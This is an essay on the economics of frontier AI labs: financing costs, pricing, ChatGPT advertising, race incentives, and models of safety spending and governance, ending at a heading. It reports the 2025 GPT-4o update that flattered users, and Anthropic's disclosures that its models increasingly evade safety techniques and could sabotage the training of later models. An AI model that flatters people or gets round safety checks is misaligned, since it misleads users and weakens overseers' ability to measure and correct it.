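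A modest slowdown could make a later crash less likely. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports this view from a Wall Street strategist, and the investment manager Richard Saperstein makes a similar argument in Croucher's article. If companies build less now, they borrow less and give demand more time to catch up. The argument applies best to the large technology companies, which can choose to slow down, but Anthropic has already promised to pay for most of its capacity through 2030.

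### When money stays available but costs more

The clearest change in late 2026 was that borrowing became more expensive for companies with weaker credit. Most of CoreWeave's existing debt costs it about 7% a year because customers with good credit ratings have signed contracts for the capacity. Investors now demand 15% to 16% on its ordinary bonds, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Borrowing $1 billion at 15% instead of 7% adds $80 million of interest in the first year.

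By the break-even formula, a higher interest rate raises the yearly cost of buildings proportionally more than that of chips. When the rate goes from 7% to 15%, the yearly cost of $1 billion of chips that last six years rises from $210 million to $264 million, or about a quarter. Most of that cost is replacing the chips, which the owner has to do at any interest rate. For a building that lasts 20 years, the yearly cost rises by about 70%.

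Higher borrowing costs would therefore affect some companies much more than others. Google can still borrow cheaply or use its own income, while a lab that rents from companies like CoreWeave would eventually pay for their higher interest through its rent. Most labs could survive paying 25% more for chips. But if all of Anthropic's computing costs rose by 25% from their third-quarter level of $9.9 billion, it would spend about $2.5 billion more a quarter, enough to turn its thin operating result into a clear loss.

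The cost of capital is already rising for the weakest borrowers, and OpenAI is having trouble raising money on its own terms. Investors and lenders had not pulled back from the whole sector by early December 2026, but they still could because of higher interest rates, too many data centres or a failure among heavily indebted suppliers. A large gap between value and revenue makes the sector more vulnerable to such shocks when it leaves the labs with thin profits, but nobody can tell from the gap's size when a shock will come or which companies would survive it.

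## How the search for revenue changes what the labs build

A lab that needs more revenue will improve whatever it can charge for, which isn't always what its users value most. The economist Michael Spence analysed this problem in 1975 for a monopoly that chooses both the price and quality of its product. Such a company can learn from its sales what its least eager buyers will pay, but not how much a better product would be worth to people who would buy it anyway.

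### The customer on the edge of buying

Suppose 100 programmers would each pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot, and 100 students would each pay up to $20. Everyone pays the same price, and running costs are negligible. At $20, the company sells to all 200 and earns $4,000 a month. At $30, it would sell only to the programmers and earn $3,000. It can now build one of two improvements:

| | Worth to each programmer | Worth to each student | Best price | Revenue | Total value |
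|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | $30 | $20 | $20 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Handles large programs | $38 | $20 | $20 | $4,000 | $5,800 |
| Writes better study plans | $30 | $23 | $23 | $4,600 | $5,300 |

The programming feature creates $800 of value a month but earns the company nothing, because a higher price would drive the students away. The study feature creates only $300 of value but earns the company $600. Half of that revenue comes from programmers, who each pay $3 more for a feature they don't use.

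When a company makes a small improvement to its product, it gains what the improvement is worth to the customer closest to leaving, multiplied by the number of customers. The total gain to society is what the improvement is worth to the average customer, multiplied by the same number. The company therefore invests too little in features that matter most to its keenest users and too much in features that matter most to people who are barely interested.

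*A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2010) extends the argument to businesses that serve several groups, such as users and advertisers. Veiga and Weyl apply it to newspapers and broadcasters, which tend to cater to the tastes of their marginal users rather than their average users.

Because the labs compete with each other, the marginal customer is often someone about to switch to a rival. That customer can easily see that a new model has set a benchmark record, but will find it hard to tell whether it will make fewer mistakes over the next year. Competition can therefore lead a lab to favour improvements that people notice quickly.

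### ChatGPT's advertising business

Advertising lets a lab earn money from people who will never subscribe. ChatGPT's ads passed $1 billion of annualized revenue in August 2026. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (November 30).

The last figure is weak evidence of growth. If it comes from multiplying that one day's sales by 365, the jump from $2 billion to $3 billion reflects less than $3 million in additional ad sales that day. The earlier rise from $1 billion to $2 billion in about three months is stronger evidence, though some of it may also be seasonal.

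Ads bring in $2 billion a year, about 4% of OpenAI's revenue. That is about $2 a year for each of its billion weekly users, compared with $240 from someone on a $20 monthly plan. The average is somewhat higher among people who see ads, since subscribers on the more expensive plans see none.

Anthropic has chosen not to sell ads. It earned its first-half revenue without them and has no plan to introduce them, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

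### When a chatbot should show an ad

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models this choice mathematically. Each time a free user asks a question, the company decides whether to put an ad in the answer. An ad brings in money if the user reads the answer, but makes the user less likely to come back. An answer without an ad earns nothing now, but it improves the user's experience of the product, and a user who has enough good experiences eventually subscribes.

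The company should show the ad if

ad revenue × chance that the user reads the answer ≥ future value after an ad-free answer − future value after an answer with an ad

Future value means the profit the company can expect from this user later, discounted because later money is worth less. Suppose an ad earns 2 cents when someone reads the answer, and half of users do, so it earns 1 cent on average. A subscriber who stays for seven months at a profit of about $4.35 a month is worth roughly $30. If an ad-free answer raises the chance of a subscription by one in 10,000, it adds 0.3 cents of future value, and the company should show the ad. For a user who is nearly ready to subscribe, the chance might rise by one in 1,000, which adds 3 cents, and the company should leave the ad out.

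A question about which laptop to buy is a good place for an ad, while a programmer's hard coding question may be worth more as a demonstration of the paid product. In simulations with 500 users over 20 rounds, a company that always showed ads earned more at first but lost users and gained fewer subscribers, and removing the ads later did not make up for the loss.

Zhang and colleagues also find that stronger rivals push a company towards ad-free answers, because annoyed users can leave. That result is less secure than it sounds, because it rests on the assumptions that ads drive people away and that competition increases the long-term advantage of ad-free answers. They also take rivals' appeal as given, but if every chatbot carries ads, users who dislike them have no better alternative. Competition also holds down subscription prices, and in the same model a lower price weakens the incentive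 to give up ad revenue to win a subscriber who is almost ready to pay.

The model helps explain why the labs have made different choices about ads. Most of ChatGPT's billion users are unlikely to subscribe, so OpenAI gives up little by showing them ads. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and would gain little from ads even if its users tolerated them.

### Nine years of Facebook without ads

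The best evidence on how ads affect users comes from Facebook. Since 2013, the company has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared these people with ordinary users in 13 countries in 2022. In a choice experiment with real money at stake, the 53,083 participants were offered $5 to $100 to go without Facebook for a month.

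The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to leave, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. The 91-cent difference could easily be due to chance. Either people don't mind the ads much, or the ads are useful enough to offset the annoyance, for example by helping people find products.

The study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18 a month, about a tenth of what Facebook was worth to these users. It could easily have missed a loss of $2 a month, or $24 a year. OpenAI earns only $2 a year per user from ads, so even if the result carried over to ChatGPT, users could still lose more from the ads than OpenAI earns.

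The researchers surveyed only active users, so anyone who had already quit because of the ads could not answer. Five of the seven authors worked for Meta during the research.

A more important limitation is that both groups used the same Facebook feed, built for a company that earns money from attention. The experiment therefore measured the effect of seeing ads, not the effect of designing a product to sell ads.

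The second effect could be larger for a chatbot. A Facebook user can scroll past an ad, but someone who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy is relying on its judgement. If a lab let advertisers influence the recommendation itself, the user might never notice. ChatGPT has carried ads for less than a year, so no comparison can yet cover as long a period as Facebook's.

### Time spent and flattery

How a lab makes money affects how long it wants a conversation to last. Suppose a chatbot could settle a translator's question in one message or draw it out over three. With ads, the longer conversation gives the lab more chances to show ads. On a flat subscription, the two extra messages only add to the lab's costs. With usage fees, they bring in revenue, but the translator pays for them and may look for a more concise model.

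Subscriptions don't remove the incentive to please people in unhelpful ways. On April 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it strikingly flattering. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and the company released it.

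A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, not that the answer was good for them. A student may rate praise for a weak essay more highly than a list of its faults. The incident shows how training a model on users' approval can teach it to flatter them, though it doesn't show that OpenAI set out to make people spend more time on ChatGPT.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that it tracked whether they returned each day, week or month. Returning is a better sign of value than long sessions, but people may return out of habit or because the chatbot always agrees with them. A company can optimise for return visits even if it sells no ads. There is little public evidence on how much such measures influence training.

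### Tiers, usage fees and free limits

Charging different customers different prices partly solves Spence's problem. In the example with 200 users, suppose the company keeps the basic chatbot at $20 and sells the programming feature in a separate plan. It can charge $28 for that plan, because programmers then keep $10 of surplus, as much as they would get from the basic chatbot. Revenue rises from $4,000 to $4,800, so the company now has a reason to build the feature.

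But the company can earn even more by making the basic plan worse. Suppose a daily limit reduces that plan's value to $22 for programmers, who often reach the limit, and to $19 for students. The company can then charge students $19 and programmers $35. Revenue rises to $5,400, while total value falls by $100 and each programmer is $7 worse off.

*Monopoly and Quality Distortion* (Besanko, Donnenfeld and White, 1987) shows that a monopolist whose customers differ in what they will pay for quality distorts its range of products by widening it. A price cap would lead the monopolist to improve the low end, because it could no longer charge as much to customers who want something better.

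A free chatbot is the lowest tier of such a range. A student who values the free version at $30 a month and the paid one at $38 won't pay $20 to upgrade, because the upgrade adds only $8 of value. If tighter limits cut the value of the free version to $15, the upgrade is worth $23 and the student pays. The lab gains $20 before costs, and the student's surplus falls from $30 to $18. Users who still won't subscribe get less value from the free version.

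Labs limit free use both to sell upgrades and to control costs, since every answer costs money to produce. The limits are less effective at selling upgrades when a student who runs out of messages on ChatGPT can continue on Gemini. That student will pay only if using several limited chatbots is too much trouble.

Usage fees raise more money from the heaviest users without making the product worse for everyone else. OpenAI appears to charge large organisations both a fixed fee and usage fees. Its offer to California public agencies waives ChatGPT Enterprise's monthly fee per user and cuts usage fees by 50%, according to EconoTimes.

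A lab that charges for usage may still have reason to make its models less wasteful. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5. At that price, customers have to run 67% more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. The lower price may lead them to do so, and even if it doesn't, a lab with close rivals may have to offer the savings.

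### Why so much effort goes into coding

Businesses pay more than households, especially for programming. According to Rijo, even the users of Anthropic's business plan who don't write code bring in an average of just under $75 a month, almost four times the price of a basic subscription. Anthropic excludes coders from that average, presumably because they spend much more.

A lab therefore has a much stronger reason to build agents that can finish a day of programming work than to build a better recipe assistant, even if hundreds of millions of people cook. This may be one reason the average user's valuation did not rise between March and July 2026.

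The labs have reasons besides revenue to focus on code. A computer can test whether a program works, which makes programming easier to train for than tasks where people disagree about the right answer. The labs also write a lot of code themselves. Some of the effort benefits other users too, since a model that can plan a large program may also be better at planning a household's move. But a feature that matters only to people who pay nothing has to compete for staff and computing power with features that large companies will pay for.

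### The reward for being ahead

Since competition passes shared improvements on to users, a lab can charge more only for what its rivals can't match. Releasing a model three months before its rivals can therefore be worth a great deal to a lab, even if users gain little from having it sooner.

Suppose two similar labs share $10 billion a year of profit before development costs. Either can spend another $3 billion to release its next model early. If only one does so, it wins enough customers to earn $9 billion before that additional cost, and the other earns $1 billion. A lab's profit is then:

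| | Rival keeps its pace | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| The lab keeps its pace | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| The lab speeds up | $6 billion | $2 billion |

The lab earns $1 billion more by speeding up, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both speed up, and each earns $2 billion instead of the $5 billion it would have earned if neither had. Users get better models earlier, but everyone has less time to find out whether those models are dangerous.

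The result depends on the cost of speeding up. At $5 billion, neither lab would do it, so more expensive capital could slow the race. The numbers are invented, but the incentive to speed up is real, because new models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue and draw customers from its rivals.

In such a race, no lab wants to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive has signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company will not do most of this unless the rest of the industry does too.

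Anthropic has since taken a small step alone. In early December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run, the long first phase of training a new model, until at least January 2027. The company will also wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. If the delay lasts only weeks, it will cost Anthropic much less than falling a full model generation behind.

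### AI that develops AI

The most ambitious way to get ahead is to automate the research itself. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which is speeding up its work. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

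Mowshowitz describes this as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says that, by the company's own account, it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The commercial appeal is that automation can widen a lab's lead. Suppose a lab is three months ahead and automation lets it work twice as fast as its rivals. Six months later, it has made a year's progress at their pace and is nine months ahead. But if the rivals automate equally well, its lead doesn't grow, and users again get most of the benefit.

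Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warned that a model with the wrong goals could undermine this work and introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Its models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

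Anthropic also said that it might develop models too quickly to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Companies have to disclose risks before they sell shares, and they list unlikely ones too, so these warnings don't show how probable Anthropic considers each outcome. But Anthropic's statement that its models already do part of its safety research describes current practice. Mowshowitz thinks the filing greatly understates the danger.

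### Customers who pay for reliability

Commercial pressure may also make AI more trustworthy. A company that lets an agent change its software loses money if the agent hides a mistake. Its managers gain nothing from a chatbot that flatters their employees. Anthropic depends heavily on a few very large customers, so losing the trust of even one would be expensive. Households that use the same models benefit too.

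Large customers are also more likely to notice rare failures. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. Someone who gives it 100 tasks a month will see this about once in eight years, while a company that gives it a million tasks a month will see it about 100 times a month. The shift towards businesses could therefore give labs more reason to make models reliable, even as it draws their attention away from what households want.

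The argument is strongest where customers can check the work. A programmer can run tests, but a client who can't read Polish can't easily judge a Polish translation. A lab that sells to such clients may earn more from text that sounds confident than from text that admits uncertainty.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports both sides. Users complained that an update was too flattering, and the company withdrew it within days. But people in the earlier trial had liked it, so a milder version might have kept its good ratings without drawing complaints. Customers also have little reason to pay to prevent harm to others, such as the victims of a cyberattack that someone else carries out with the same model.

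## What the gap does to spending on safety

Customers have little reason to pay for protection against harm to other people, so a lab has to cover most of that cost itself. Safety spending is what making models safe costs a lab in staff, computing power and forgone revenue, beyond what customers pay for. It includes checking whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but mostly excludes teaching a model to write code with fewer bugs, because programmers pay for that.

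How much a lab spends on safety probably depends less on its revenue than on how much of the damage from a disaster it would bear. A lab that keeps little of the value it creates will not necessarily neglect safety.

### What the labs disclose

No major lab appears to publish a full safety budget, though Anthropic comes closest. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026.

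Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for that estimate, and the week it covers may not be typical. The figure leaves out salaries and forgone revenue, and it may include work that customers would have paid for anyway.

According to Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If the third quarter had the same split and all of the 73% was research, 6% of that research spending would be roughly $430 million for the quarter, or $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 3% of revenue. Applying the same 6% to Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 gives about $250 million for that year.

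OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published comparable figures on computing power, staff or money for 2025 or 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimated in March that the people at these companies who focus on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds perhaps 300 to 500 passengers. If each safety employee cost $1 million a year, the whole industry's safety staff would cost less than Anthropic's safety compute.

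Published research is another possible measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify the titles of each lab's research outputs as safety or not, then estimates how the safety share changes over time. The comparison between labs is weak, because DeepMind's list includes ordinary papers while the lists for OpenAI and Anthropic come from posts on their websites. A lab that publicizes its safety work will also look more committed than one that does the same work quietly.

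Anthropic's stock-market filing contains far more about risk than about the cost of reducing it. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the company manages computing as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so investors can't tell from the accounts how much it spends on safety.

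### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including for extra capacity between quarterly budget meetings. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote after resigning that it had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

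Tech Brew reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's remark is poor evidence of what the company does, but OpenAI has published no number that would resolve the question.

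The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. And because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's capacity grew, even if OpenAI had kept the promise. If capacity tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

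A safety team can go without resources even during a boom. OpenAI was short of chips in these months, not money, and a product team could show what it would do with them by the next quarter. Several sources said the safety team's shortage worsened after November 2023, when its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman and then lost his influence once Altman returned. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

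### How much a lab would choose to spend

A simple model helps to separate the effect of revenue from the effect of what a lab has to lose. Suppose a disaster would cost the world L, and its probability is p if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending s lowers the probability to

p × e^(−s/c)

Here c measures how expensive safety is. Each time spending rises by c, the remaining risk falls by about 63%. If a lab bears a share k of the loss, its total expected cost is

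s + p × e^(−s/c) × k × L

The lab should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. This happens at

s = c × ln(pkL ÷ c)

If the probability of a disaster is 1%, the loss is $100 trillion and c is $1 billion, then k is 1 for society and the best spending is $1 billion × ln(1,000), or about $6.9 billion. If the disaster would wipe out a lab worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it sold shares, the lab can't lose more than it is worth. Its k is therefore 1.5%, and its best spending is $1 billion × ln(15), or about $2.7 billion.

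The lab therefore spends $2.7 billion on safety, about 40% of the $6.9 billion that would be best for society. This leaves a one in 1,500 chance of disaster, compared with one in 100,000 at the higher amount. Spending the other $4.2 billion would reduce the expected loss to the world by about $66 billion.

| Situation | Best for society | Best for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $6.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
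| Probability of disaster is 10% | $9.2 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Probability of disaster is 0.1% | $4.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Safety is ten times as expensive (c = $10 billion) | $46 billion | $4.1 billion |
| The lab is worth half as much | $6.9 billion | $2.0 billion |

The numbers are invented, so the closeness of $2.7 billion to the $1.7 billion estimate for Anthropic's safety compute means little. How spending changes with the price of safety is more informative. Even a selfish lab buys a fair amount of safety when it is cheap, but when it is ten times as expensive, the spending that is best for the lab rises by only about half, while the spending that is best for society rises almost sevenfold.

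The formula does not include revenue. Revenue affects safety spending only if the lab can't find the cash, or if low revenue makes the company less valuable and so gives it less to lose. Halving a large lab's value lowers its best spending on safety by only $0.7 billion, but a loss of value can lead a small or failing lab to spend nothing. In the starting case, this happens when the lab is worth less than $100 billion, because the first dollar spent on safety would save it less than a dollar.

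Closing the value-revenue gap would help only a little. If one lab captured all $183 billion a year of American consumer surplus from AI, that income would be worth about $3.7 trillion at a 5% discount rate. The lab would then have $5.2 trillion to lose, and its optimal spending on safety would rise from $2.7 billion to $3.9 billion. Most of the loss would still fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

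### How much society should be willing to pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) arrives at far larger sums. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large.

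Jones starts from the value that American policymakers put on a life, around $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most scenarios in Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even without counting any benefit to future generations. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year.

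The difference from $6.9 billion comes mainly from assumptions about how expensive safety is. By Jones's valuation, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, 34 times the loss in the simple model. Because the best amount for society to spend grows only with the logarithm of the loss, this raises it to just $10.4 billion. If c is also $100 billion instead of $1 billion, that amount rises to about $580 billion, or two years of spending at 1% of GDP. A lab worth $1.5 trillion would then spend nothing, since its expected loss would be only $15 billion, which is less than c.

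The case for very large budgets depends on how much safety the money would buy, and nobody has measured this well. A field with a few hundred specialists could not usefully spend $300 billion next year, though it might usefully spend much more than it does now if people had time to train and the labs supplied the chips.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a still higher figure. It finds that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid doom, even if the probability of doom is only 1%, which is near the bottom of the range among AI experts. The calculation assumes that this payment removes the risk completely, so the result is the most that complete safety would be worth, not a sensible budget for research that might fail. The paper also quotes an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety, and calls the underinvestment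 "colossal".

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the case for such numbers doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh very heavily today. Some people resist the numbers because they associate them with that view, but standard cost-benefit analysis, of the kind governments already use for road safety, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Governments are also more natural funders than labs, because a government's citizens bear much more of the loss from a catastrophe than a company's shareholders do.

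### When a lab runs short of money

A lab under financial pressure could cut safety first, because the benefits are distant and mostly go to others. But the savings would be too small to rescue the company. If OpenAI's spending on safety compute matched the estimate for Anthropic, eliminating it would have reduced OpenAI's adjusted third-quarter loss by about 4%.

The more serious danger is that a desperate lab may take greater risks with its models. Suppose a lab is worth $50 billion but will go bankrupt next year unless its new model succeeds. Releasing the model before testing is complete might rescue the company. If the release causes a disaster, the shareholders lose a company they expected to lose anyway. The lab's accounts might show no change in safety spending, even though it is taking far greater risks.

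There is no good public evidence on how often either thing happens. Without regular figures, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI reduced or increased its safety work during its funding difficulties in late 2026. A pullback that cut a lab's value without threatening its survival would probably harm its safety spending less than one that brought it close to failure.

### The cost of falling behind

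Rivalry makes safety more expensive, because chips and researchers that work on safety can't also help a lab stay ahead. Suppose each dollar that a lab moves into safety costs it another m dollars in lost business. Its best spending becomes

s = c × ln(pkL ÷ [c × (1 + m)])

In the starting case, a lab that loses one extra dollar of profit for each dollar it spends on safety spends $2.0 billion instead of $2.7 billion. If it loses four extra dollars, it spends $1.1 billion. A rule that applied equally to every lab would remove this penalty, since nobody would fall behind. Unless the rule required more, each lab would again spend $2.7 billion, still far below society's $6.9 billion.

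Anthropic's behaviour fits this picture. The company says in its filing that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. This meant giving up revenue. The company doesn't say how much, and investors might not welcome a precise estimate of the lost profits. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety, to make the company sound like a normal one.

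Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but it is much less willing to slow its overall progress alone. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". During the same weeks, the nonprofit METR was examining Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic has also argued for a verifiable option to pause frontier development so that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) can catch up, according to The Decoder.

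This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because if Anthropic slowed alone, its rivals might reach the same capabilities a few months later with less care, and Anthropic would have less money and influence. But every lab can make this argument, including those that would never slow down.

One lab, Moonshot, has accepted a visible loss of capability without waiting for an agreement. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The model is still good at hacking, and Moonshot may have lost little business outside computer security. But changing the training data is one of the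 few safeguards available to an open-weight developer, which can't monitor users or block their requests after it publishes the weights.

Governments have not yet set a minimum for safety spending that applies to all AI developers. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitor their models, with independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of computing power for safety research. In 2024, a group of prominent researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, more than five times Anthropic's 6%.

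A minimum on safety spending would be hard to enforce. A cloud company can see how much computing a lab uses and whether the lab is training a model or answering queries. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder, and some work is both. A lab that had to spend a third of its budget on safety would have a strong incentive to relabel capability projects as safety research.

### Customers, courts and third parties

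Large business customers pay for reliability, which requires tests and monitoring tools that may also prevent wider harm. For example, a bank wants an agent to stay within its permissions, which is part of what the public wants too. But customers don't have the same reason to pay for preventing harm that falls on other people.

*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for treating catastrophes, rogue agents and lost jobs only as costs that might reach Anthropic's shareholders. Chakravorti's own register of AI harms has 103 entries, many about people who never bought anything from an AI company, such as Kenyan workers who had to label traumatic material. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else.

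Courts can raise k by making a lab pay for harm it does to others, but a lab can't pay more than it is worth. If a model caused $100 billion of damage, a lab worth $1.5 trillion could pay for all of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would make the lab take the full cost into account. If the damage were $100 trillion, the lab could pay at most 1.5% of it, even if courts still functioned afterwards. Liability therefore gives labs good reason to prevent medium-sized accidents but adds almost no incentive to prevent the largest ones.

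### Who gives up the computing power

Extra compute for safety has to come from either serving customers or research into more capable models. Taking it from serving customers makes their service slower or more limited, so consumer surplus falls immediately. If it comes from research instead, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models.

Gan compares the two in a model of a single lab during an 18-month period of very rapid progress. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, customers 45% and safety 5%. A regulator then allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of their service over the period, about two months' worth. Accepting that loss raises the safety share to almost 15% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the probability further, to 51%, because knowledge gained early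 protects against all the later dangers.

These probabilities combine a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group, with Gan's assumptions about how safety research works, and they are not forecasts. If the risk starts at 25%, the early safety work lowers it to 14%.

Whether customers lose less from slower capability research or from reduced service depends largely on research's current share of compute. In Gan's main case, they lose less from slower research when that share is above 64%. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, which suggests that slowing research would be the better option for them. But that 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so research's true share could be below 64%.

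Anthropic says that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that the company sells less computing power than customers would buy and keeps the rest for research. If Gan is right, Anthropic already gives up a lot of revenue, mostly to stay at the frontier and only in small part for safety.

### What a slowdown would do

A funding pullback could reduce safety spending and still make AI safer, if it slowed capability research enough. In Gan's model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. For example, a lab learns from watching how people use its existing models. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share:

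speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(new safety share ÷ original share)

Suppose a lab short of money cuts safety's share of its spending to a quarter of the original level, which slows its learning about safety to 75% of the earlier speed. If the most capable model arrives after 24 months instead of 18, the lab will have learned as much by then as it would have in 18 months at the original speed (0.75 × 24 = 18). A longer delay would leave it better prepared than under the original plan.

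The length of the delay depends on how fast computing power grows. If it doubles every six months, halving the share for capability research delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, less than the six months the lab needs, because the lab soon has more chips to make up for the cut. If computing power weren't growing, the same cut would cause a delay of 7.5 months, which is enough. A deep pullback that stopped data-centre construction would therefore be better for safety than a mild one in which labs trimmed their safety teams and kept receiving new chips.

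Slower progress means more months in which existing models might cause harm, a risk that Gan's model includes. The model also limits how far the lab may fall behind, but it does not include a rival that speeds up in response. If American investors withdrew while a government elsewhere kept funding development, the world might gain little extra time and a less careful lab might take the lead. A pullback also tends to hurt the weakest companies most, and they could be desperate enough to take the gamble described earlier.

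### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's legal structure makes it harder for shareholders to force cuts in safety work. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose purpose, according to its filing, is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's lasting good. Its directors must also consider the people its conduct affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits.

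In the simple model, this lets the board use a larger k than shareholders would. If directors gave harm to the world a tenth of the weight, k would be 10% and the best amount to spend would be $4.6 billion instead of $2.7 billion. Ordinary shareholders who disliked this could not outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors.

Shareholders could still sell their shares. Anthropic may need to raise more money before its revenue covers its compute commitments, and if directors gave up too much profit, new investors would pay less for shares or not invest at all. Anthropic's structure therefore protects safety spending best while the company has plenty of cash, as it did at the end of 2026.

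Anthropic's corporate structure permits safety spending but doesn't require it. The founders, who have the most influence, could decide that staying ahead is the best way to make AI safe. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the company's trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Chakravorti says Anthropic's public-benefit reports describe the company's efforts rather than their results.

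### Outside money that depends on share prices

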